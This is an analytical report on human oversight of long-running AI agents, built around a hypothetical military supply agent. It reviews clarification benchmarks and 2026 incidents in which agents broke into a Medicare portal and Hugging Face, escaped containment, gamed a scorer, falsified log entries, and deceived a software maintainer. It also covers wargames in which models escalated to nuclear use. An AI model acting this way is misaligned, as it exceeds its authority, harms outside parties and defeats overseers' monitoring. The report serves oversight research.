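If an officer finds an ambiguity before the agent starts, no shipment goes out under the wrong reading. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of human oversight should move to before the agent starts. Requiring a person to approve each action removes the benefit of having an agent, and someone who reviews patterns afterwards may see the harm only once it has happened.

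Baum and colleagues start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervising machines, which divides the work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to oddities. It also conflicts most with the reason for using agents. Baum and colleagues would therefore put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand, and into learning afterwards.

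The result is what they call a normative agenda, a written account of the terms on which the agent works. Like the supply agent's delegation, it sets out the task and the limits of the agent's authority. It also states when the agent must hand a decision to a person, and which values and commitments to consider when the rules don't settle a case. Someone has to write these values down because the agent, unlike a human assistant, hasn't picked them up from colleagues. People revise the agenda after each round of work.

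The main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Over a week, it declines many meetings, each for a good reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. The leader would never have accepted this pattern, but she wouldn't have seen it by approving refusals one at a time.

Periodic review can reveal problems that are hard to see in individual decisions. A supply agent that always minimises transport costs could leave one remote unit short of everything, even if each shipment decision was reasonable on its own. An officer looking at a table of the week's deliveries by unit would see the shortage within a minute, but might well miss it when approving 1,400 decisions one at a time.

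Before launch, the ministry could run the agent on an old week's 1,400 requests and check the results. A random sample of 30 would have the same 79% chance of finding a misreading that affects 70 decisions, but staff would find it before any lorry left. They could take several days over the check, since they would do it once rather than every Monday. If this rehearsal settled half of the questions that would otherwise come up, the officer would have 7 to answer each week instead of 14, with 25 minutes left for a dozen checks.

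Running the same requests several times could reveal more. Richard and colleagues point out that agents can produce different plans from identical inputs. Requests whose answers change from run to run are a natural place to look for unclear instructions, though testers usually treat this variation as a nuisance. Repeated runs would not reveal an instruction that the agent misreads the same way every time.

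Baum and colleagues don't claim that anyone can write a complete agenda in advance, because they expect people to discover some of their own commitments only when an agent violates them. An agenda written today also can't include later events, such as the postponement next month of a battalion's departure. For those cases they rely on conditions under which the agent hands the decision to a person. These conditions fit a weekly channel badly, because if one is met on Tuesday and nobody is available until Monday, the decision waits six days. To work as intended, the agenda needs a duty officer, or at least a default for when nobody replies.

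Baum and colleagues also require corrections to take effect quickly enough for the next review to examine work done under the new terms. If a change takes two days to reach every part of the supply agent, 20 of the next 70 affected decisions will still follow the old reading, and the officer may wrongly conclude that the correction failed. Baum and colleagues say an organisation that can't meet these conditions for a high-risk system should postpone deployment. Their argument is philosophical and includes no trial. It is strongest for ambiguities that recur, which also seem, from the arithmetic, to be the most worth finding early.

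### What a field trial would have to measure

A ministry could gather the missing evidence by giving the same agent to twenty depots, with identical permissions and instructions, and randomly assigning half of them to daily contact and half to weekly contact. After three months, the two groups would swap schedules. The agent would handle only goods that would do little harm if misplaced.

For each doubtful or mistaken decision, staff would record when it happened, whether the agent flagged it, when a person learned of it, how many similar decisions had gone out by then, and what it took to reverse those that were still reversible. They would also need to record the harm caused by waiting, which is easy to overlook because nobody files a report when, for example, a generator arrives six days late. Independent reviewers would have to read a large random sample of all decisions, because a trial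 that counted only the errors officers noticed on Mondays would make inattentive officers look successful.

The officer's ability to recognise errors needs its own test. Staff could slip two invented records with known mistakes into each Monday's sample of 30. After a year, they would have about a hundred invented records, enough to estimate the recognition rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why, because approval rates rise both when a system improves and when people stop paying attention. The invented records would help staff tell whether the system had improved or people had stopped paying attention.

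The results would bear directly on the dispute over delegation. If most of the lasting damage came from questions the agent raised that nobody answered in time, a duty officer would help the depots more than a better model would. If it came from misreadings the agent never flagged, more frequent meetings would help only as far as officers could spot the errors, and tight outside limits would be justified. If weekly contact led to about the same damage as daily contact, supporters of delegation by intent would have good evidence for using it in routine supply work, but not for decisions left out of the trial as a precaution.

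## Whether AI systems ask when their instructions run out

The officer can only answer questions that the supply agent brings to the Monday meeting. The agent first has to notice that the line about units preparing to deploy doesn't settle whether a battalion on standby counts. It then has to judge whether the question is worth part of the officer's hour, and apply the officer's ruling for weeks, through thousands of other decisions. An agent may recognise ambiguity well but choose badly what to ask, or ask good questions and later lose the answers.

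### Removing information on purpose

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AI agents could already do, at least in part, and removed the goal, a rule or threshold, the data source, or background knowledge from the instructions. This produced 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. They ran each agent with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. This user was a second language model that knew the missing details and replied at once.

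An MCP-Atlas task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task with full instructions. It solved 47% when information was missing, and 78% when it could also ask questions, which it did in 73% of its attempts. With the option to ask, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 42% to 74% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 65%. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash in only half. None of the three models got back to its score with full instructions.

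Most of the models asked questions less often on coding tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 11% of its attempts and solved no more tasks with the question-asking tool than without it. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 69% without the tool to 91% with it.

Pu and colleagues also found that agents could sometimes tell something was missing when a detail was deleted, but often made a confident and wrong assumption when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file". "Preparing to deploy" is a similarly vague phrase because it reads as if it were complete. A ministry might get more questions from an agent by leaving a blank in the instructions than by filling it with a vague phrase.

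### Gaps that appear only during the work

Pu and colleagues removed information only from the opening instructions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted gaps that an agent would mostly discover while working. Their 300 tasks, half code repairs and half database queries, contain three to five gaps each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". About 42% of the gaps are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. If the agent asks about a planted gap, it gets the answer. Any other question gets the reply "irrelevant question".

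| Model | Database tasks solved: full information | Database tasks solved: must ask | Database gaps raised | Code tasks solved: full information | Code tasks solved: must ask | Code gaps raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
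| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Part of the steep fall in success comes from the scoring, because an agent passes only if it resolves every gap in a task. If an agent finds each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all four gaps in a typical task about 14% of the time, and will do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks, so missed gaps could explain nearly all of its failures there. A depot decision would usually contain at most one gap, so the share of gaps raised is a better guide to what a ministry should expect than the success rate.

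Suppose a week's orders contain 20 real ambiguities. If the supply agent performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on databases, it would raise 12 of them and silently guess at the other eight. About 54% of its questions would address a real ambiguity, so if each of those settled one, it would ask about 22 questions in total, and the officer has time for 12. If it performed like GPT-5.4, it would ask only about eight questions, which fit easily into the hour, but it would guess at 15 or 16 of the 20 ambiguities. An officer who judged the agents by how smoothly Mondays went would prefer the second, even though it guesses more often.

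Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task without access to the database, and it raised 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. This result bears on the proposal by Baum and colleagues to move much of human oversight to before the agent starts. Asking an agent whether it has questions about its written instructions will probably reveal very few gaps. A trial run on a past week's requests should reveal many more, because the agent would encounter the awkward cases directly.

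### Whether a doubt is worth a question

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting models to ask when they were unsure wasn't enough on question-answering tasks. The models either asked for clarification on every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information.

Training worked better. Li and colleagues rewarded a small model for questions whose answers made the correct result more likely, and separately for asking only when the query was ambiguous. The model beat the strongest rival method they tested, which used a larger model. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, improving both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between code and databases. Poor asking therefore seems correctable, and developers may already have reduced it. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's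 leading model in late 2026.

What an agent is told about its user also affects how often it asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one version of the instructions that the user was in a live session waiting for questions, and in another that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. In 300 attempts with each version, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Some of the questions it dropped would have been useful, since access to the waiting user raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for access to the executive.

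An agent that can reach its officer only once a week is in much the same position as one that works for a busy executive. Some reluctance to ask is sensible, since waiting for an answer delays the work longer when contact is rare. But a ministry that writes "do not trouble the officer with minor matters" may suppress questions it would have wanted to hear. It would do better to have the agent list every real doubt for the weekly contact, whether or not the agent waits for an answer before acting.

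Published asking rates vary a good deal with the set-up. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on tasks that Pu and colleagues had adapted from TheAgentCompany, a simulated firm. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In Pu and colleagues' own runs on TheAgentCompany tasks, the same models had asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts, respectively. The two studies used different selections of tasks and may have differed in other ways. Neither set of figures is a good forecast of how often an agent would ask under a ministry's own instructions and software.

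In the sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2 asked questions more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that selective asking is better.

### When the answer arrives late

The simulated users in these benchmarks answered immediately, but people contacted through a weekly channel can't. Another experiment by Gulati and colleagues comes closest to testing late answers. They measured how many actions an agent with full instructions needs for a task, then gave an agent with incomplete instructions the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The agent couldn't ask questions, so the results show only how much the information helped at each point.

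On MCP-Atlas, agents solved 80% of tasks when they had full instructions from the start, and 40% when the goal was left out and they were never told it. Telling them the goal 10% of the way through raised their success rate to 78%. Telling them at 30% raised it to only 50%, and by 70% it no longer helped. Information about where to find data kept a little of its value until roughly halfway. This makes sense because the goal shapes everything an agent does afterwards, while a data source affects only some of the steps.

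In Gulati and colleagues' code-repair tests, late answers still helped. Agents that lacked the goal solved 46% of tasks with no answer and 71% when the answer came at the 90% mark, and late information about rules and data sources also beat none. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. However, the groups were small, and late answers may help more with code than with other work because an agent can rewrite code. After a late answer, a depot can redo tomorrow's transport plan, but it can't recall generators that a battalion has already connected.

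Agents also tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. Since questions about the goal lose their value fastest, a ministry should start the agent on a new kind of work shortly before a meeting. If the agent starts on Tuesday morning, the task's most valuable questions will go unanswered for six days, until the next meeting.

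### Questions in everyday use

Benchmarks use deliberate gaps in instructions, so it helps to know what agents do in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can to some extent recognize when it is uncertain. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that another Claude model did the classifying.

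Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. An officer who checks in weekly would want as few of those questions as possible, because the agent could usually pick an approach itself.

The reasons people interrupted are more troubling for a weekly channel. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, so it had carried on without something it needed. A programmer at the keyboard can catch this within minutes. Half of all turns, the stretches of work between one human message and the next stop, lasted 45 seconds or less, and even the longest one in a thousand lasted only around 45 minutes. The supply agent would have nobody to interrupt it between weekly contacts.

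### How long a task an agent can finish

An agent that asks for guidance when it should also has to work reliably until the next meeting. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

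In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is well short of a working week of about 40 hours. METR finds a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on longer tasks that it hasn't been given.

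The gap between the two horizons also shows how quickly reliability costs length. A curve of the kind METR fits has roughly the form

P(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task of *h* hours and *H* is the 50% horizon. With *H* at 16 hours and 80% success at three hours, β is about 0.83. The same curve would put 95% success at tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% at under four minutes. These are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one. But a depot would care about that end of the curve, since 99% success on 1,400 decisions still leaves 14 errors a week.

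Those errors may be concentrated in particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks near the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent that allocates medical stores badly once may well do it every time.

The time horizon fits the supply agent poorly in other ways. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and most of the supply agent's week is also made up of short, separate tasks. METR also writes its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check. This makes them fair to humans and models, but it removes the ambiguities that a clarification channel is meant to resolve, so a model with a one-month horizon could still never ask what "preparing to deploy" means.

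METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure is second-hand, but if it is right, METR's measurements now extend to a week of human labour.

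Results in the same update were weaker on tasks where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a battalion on standby deserves priority is probably more like these tasks than like repairing code, though the order's purpose gives the agent more guidance.

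METR (2026) found in June that its test result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. It detected such attempts more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

Data from real work point to shorter horizons. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed if the agents could have reached a human only once a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task an agent can handle in practice. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than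 METR's trend would predict. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, but his explanation that real work is messier than a benchmark agrees with METR's own caveats.

### Keeping to an answer

When an agent runs for days, its record outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once. The surrounding software then replaces older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction. Nijkamp and colleagues warn that compaction can erase constraints without notice. Monday's ruling on standby battalions could be lost this way on Thursday, and the agent would go back to its earlier interpretation.

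*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes several ways that agents fail. They lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift quietly from the goal. Being able to read very long texts doesn't prevent these failures, because a model may still keep nothing from one session to the next. The survey doesn't give a rate of drift that planners could use, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. Only ten of the 1,419 relevant papers from their first search covered why long tasks fail and how to oversee long-running agents, so they searched again for more.

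The ten-day agent that Nijkamp and colleagues built guards against forgetting by keeping a copy of everything important outside the model's working text. At the start of each session and after every compaction, it reads a short file on the current state of the work, then the person's standing decisions, the plan and the open questions. The agent went through 47 resets without losing track of the work.

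The system's questions pass through several levels before any reach a person. A cheap model does the routine work, and the session that directs the project reviews it. Work that fails review goes back with comments, and if it fails again, it goes to a stronger model. Only listed types of decisions go to the person. Separately, a reviewer session that hasn't seen the conversation reads the plan and the evidence before important steps. In 30 reviews, it made seven critical findings, including a way for an agent to pass the automatic check without solving the task.

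For a depot, the ladder would keep trivial questions out of the Monday hour. But if a battalion's departure was postponed yesterday and the message never reached the supply system, a stronger model would not have that information either. It may produce a better-argued guess, which the agent would then treat as settling the matter. The list of decisions reserved for the officer should therefore include the meaning of an unclear order, even when every model on the ladder gives the same interpretation.

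Standing decisions have a similar weakness. A ruling about one standby battalion may not apply to another that has a provisional date, but an agent that rereads the ruling every morning could keep applying it to both. Each ruling should include its reason and an expiry date.

### From software to supplies

Most of this evidence comes from software work. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Claude Code is a programming tool, and the ten-day project reproduced a machine-learning result. TheAgentCompany's tasks are closer to office work, but in Gulati and colleagues' study, agents solved at most 29% of any group of them even with full instructions, so we can learn little from it about how much asking helps.

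A supply agent could do better or worse than these results suggest. A programmer's agent can run a test and find out within seconds that it guessed wrong, while a supply agent may not find out until a unit complains. Much of the information it needs is also not written down. But its decisions are shorter and more alike than repairs to a large program, so one good answer could settle many of them.

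Military researchers have begun to describe suitable tests. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) would test agents for Brazil's armed forces in a simulated joint exercise. The test would measure how often safeguards detect drift from the task, how often people override the agent and how long approvals take, and it would report reliability by length of task. The listed measures don't include whether an agent asks when it should. The proposed system has no prototype yet, and it would limit agents in administrative work to reports and analyses, far less authority than the supply agent has.

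A ministry could add that by using Trinh and colleagues' method. It would collect a few hundred past supply orders that a quartermaster could resolve only by phoning somebody, and remove the answers from the files. It would also include orders that look vague but can be resolved from the files, so that an agent couldn't do well by asking about everything. Each agent would then work through a simulated month three times, once with full information, once with immediate answers to its questions, and once with answers only on Mondays. Staff would reset the agent's working text several times and change one ruling halfway through.

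They would record the share of gaps in its instructions that the agent raised, the share of its questions that were necessary, and whether it held back irreversible shipments while it waited for answers. In the fourth week they would check how many decisions still followed the rulings from the first week. If the agents found about the same share of gaps as they do in code and databases, the ministry could rely on the cheaper software tests when a new model came out. If they didn't, it would have to repeat the depot test for every model. Experienced supply clerks should take the depot test too, since nobody knows how many of these gaps a person would miss.

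## What AI systems have done beyond their instructions

Benchmarks that deliberately leave out information measure how often agents guess when they should ask, but they provide much less evidence about agents that pursue a goal by unauthorized means. The best public evidence of that behavior comes from incidents in the summer of 2026, which also provide real detection delays to compare with those invented for the supply agent.

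### A break-in during desk research

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The breach occurred early on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

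*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for research. The company later said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, so detection took up to 54 days. If OpenAI had met every Monday to discuss the agent, it would have held eight meetings in that time, but they would have helped only if somebody had opened the right record. A reviewer who read a million runs chosen at random from a billion would have a one in a thousand chance of opening any particular run.

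OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Its email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Although staff checked that inbox daily, they didn't see the message for a day and a half, until 2.12 p.m. on 11 September. That was exactly twelve weeks after the break-in. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in on 19 September.

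More than a third of those twelve weeks passed after OpenAI had recorded the intrusion. OpenAI could stop its agent, but only the Australian agency could close the portal, so both needed to know about the intrusion. A ministry would face the same problem if its supply agent emptied a hospital's reserve. The Monday officer could correct the agent, but the hospital would also need to hear about the shortage in time to find supplies elsewhere.

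### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased research model. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and has to build a working attack. The agents had permission to attack that software inside an isolated environment. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

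From 11 to 13 July, agents from these tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many copies of one model can therefore make the same mistake in practice, and here the agents also recruited one another. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of the work assignments on their shared message board.

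In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

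The later account rests on much better evidence, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. However, its three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had only six days at OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they note.

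Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about separate activity on OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, and on 20 July staff found evidence linking their agents to the attack. This was nine days after the attack began and twelve days after the agents first reached the public internet.

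11 July was a Saturday, so a regular Monday meeting would have fallen on the last day of the attack. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, because the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over the weekend. The meeting could still have revealed the cause a week before OpenAI found it, if someone had looked at the right runs.

### Warnings that did not stop the work

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before July. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating in this way and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these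 as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service that supplied them with software packages. Staff took it offline on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator-level control. Staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

A person had therefore learned about serious misconduct two weeks before the attack. Detecting misconduct quickly does little good if the person who learns of it lets the work continue. The June responders had to judge, during a busy test, whether odd behaviour mattered. A ministry could make that judgement easier by listing beforehand which findings require stopping the agent, such as any use of an account that nobody assigned to it.

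OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. If its teams receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. The company also says its current monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim rests on OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the company's planned fixes.

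The incident also weakens the case for relying on limits outside the AI system. OpenAI's agents were behind such limits, but they got out through a service that was part of their containment. Kaul and colleagues' guarantees depend on nobody having stolen the keys that sign an agent's permissions, and in July OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key for the shared service. Outside limits can still help, since most software is harder to break and a supply agent has no reason to be trained in hacking. But the ministry should keep the program that counts the agent's budget on a system the agent can't reach.

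It should do the same with the records the Monday officer reads. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7% of the agent records they examined, where agents had tested ways to make one action look like another. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own graders and monitors see.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. The institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had the developers' misuse filters switched off. It didn't tell the agents to leave real people and organisations alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training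 needed such an instruction.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this the clearest case it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

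All 19 actions came from two of the seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs, though a true rate as high as about 7% could produce that result by chance.

These percentages are poor forecasts because the runs weren't fully independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left online. An agent's misconduct can therefore outlast the run in which it began. If the supply agent left a false priority listing in a shared file, another agent could still read it after the supply agent was switched off.

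The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, a security monitor flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says several outcomes depended more on people being alert than on technical barriers. It also admits that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

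The three delays compare with a Monday meeting as follows:

| Incident | Conduct began | Operator learned | Delay | Mondays in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 8 |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 1 |
| UK institute's runs | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | 1 |

For the supply agent, the mean wait until the next meeting is 3.5 days. Only the UK institute had a shorter delay, and the Medicare delay was about fifteen times as long. A weekly meeting that reliably revealed such conduct would have shortened OpenAI's delay in both cases. But automatic alerts started both July discoveries, and nobody has shown that a person reading a sample of records would have noticed as quickly. A ministry with a weekly channel would therefore need alerts that run all week and somebody with the authority to respond to them.

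### Misreadings, overreach and broken tasks

These incidents had several causes, each of which needs a different remedy, so they aren't simply proof that AI agents don't follow instructions.

None of the three incidents is a clear case of an agent misreading an order. The supply agent that counts a standby battalion as "preparing to deploy" treats the shipment as authorised in its reasoning, whereas the Hugging Face attackers' reasoning treated the attack as out of scope. The incidents are therefore very weak evidence of how often a ministry's agent would misread a vague instruction, and a better-worded instruction would not prevent an agent from overreaching to satisfy it.

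People had often set the agents impossible tasks. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. It spent a long time looking for a way around the block and tried unsuccessfully to break through to the internet. If it had told someone that it couldn't open the files, that person could have fixed the problem or cancelled the task. A supply agent would be in the same position if an order referred to an annex that nobody had uploaded.

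ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The UK institute found that faulty instructions in some of its runs had led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents in other runs had everything they needed for the intended solution and still went beyond the test, so broken tasks explain only part of the behaviour.

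Training seems to explain some of the rest. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. Developers want agents that work for days to be persistent, but OpenAI acknowledges that persistence can also make misconduct worse.

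This is a particular problem when humans check in only periodically. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board. A supply agent that gets stuck on Tuesday has six days to look for a workaround. If the depot has no generators left and the task is to equip a battalion by Friday, the agent might use a clerk's account to take back stock that another unit is counting on. The ministry's default on silence should therefore cover blocked tasks as well as unclear ones. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the agent would put the task on Monday's list and move on.

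Explicit limits also appear to help. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI has an interest in this result. The test also changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't show how much a written prohibition achieves alone. But a prohibition takes almost no effort to write, and the UK institute had left one out.

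### Simulated crises

The incidents involved agents that broke into computers, and they do not show how a model would judge when to use force. Researchers have mostly studied that question with wargames. In 2024, Rivera and co-authors found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

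Those studies tested models that are now old, mostly in single decisions or simplified games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in longer simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals.

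On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their thirty options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both actions took effect at the same time. The side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some nuclear-level actions turned out, by chance, to be more severe than the model had chosen.

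At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side at least threatened strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that the accident rule then escalated.

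GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in scenarios without a deadline, and it lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. This also applies to a depot, where an agent that is cautious in an unhurried rehearsal might not be cautious the day before the only lorry leaves.

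One objection is that the rules reward bold play. If territory decides the winner and the more aggressive side gains it, a model that escalates may just be playing the game well. The prompts also encouraged bold play. In one game, Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". If this objection is right, the results reflect the game's incentives and are weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

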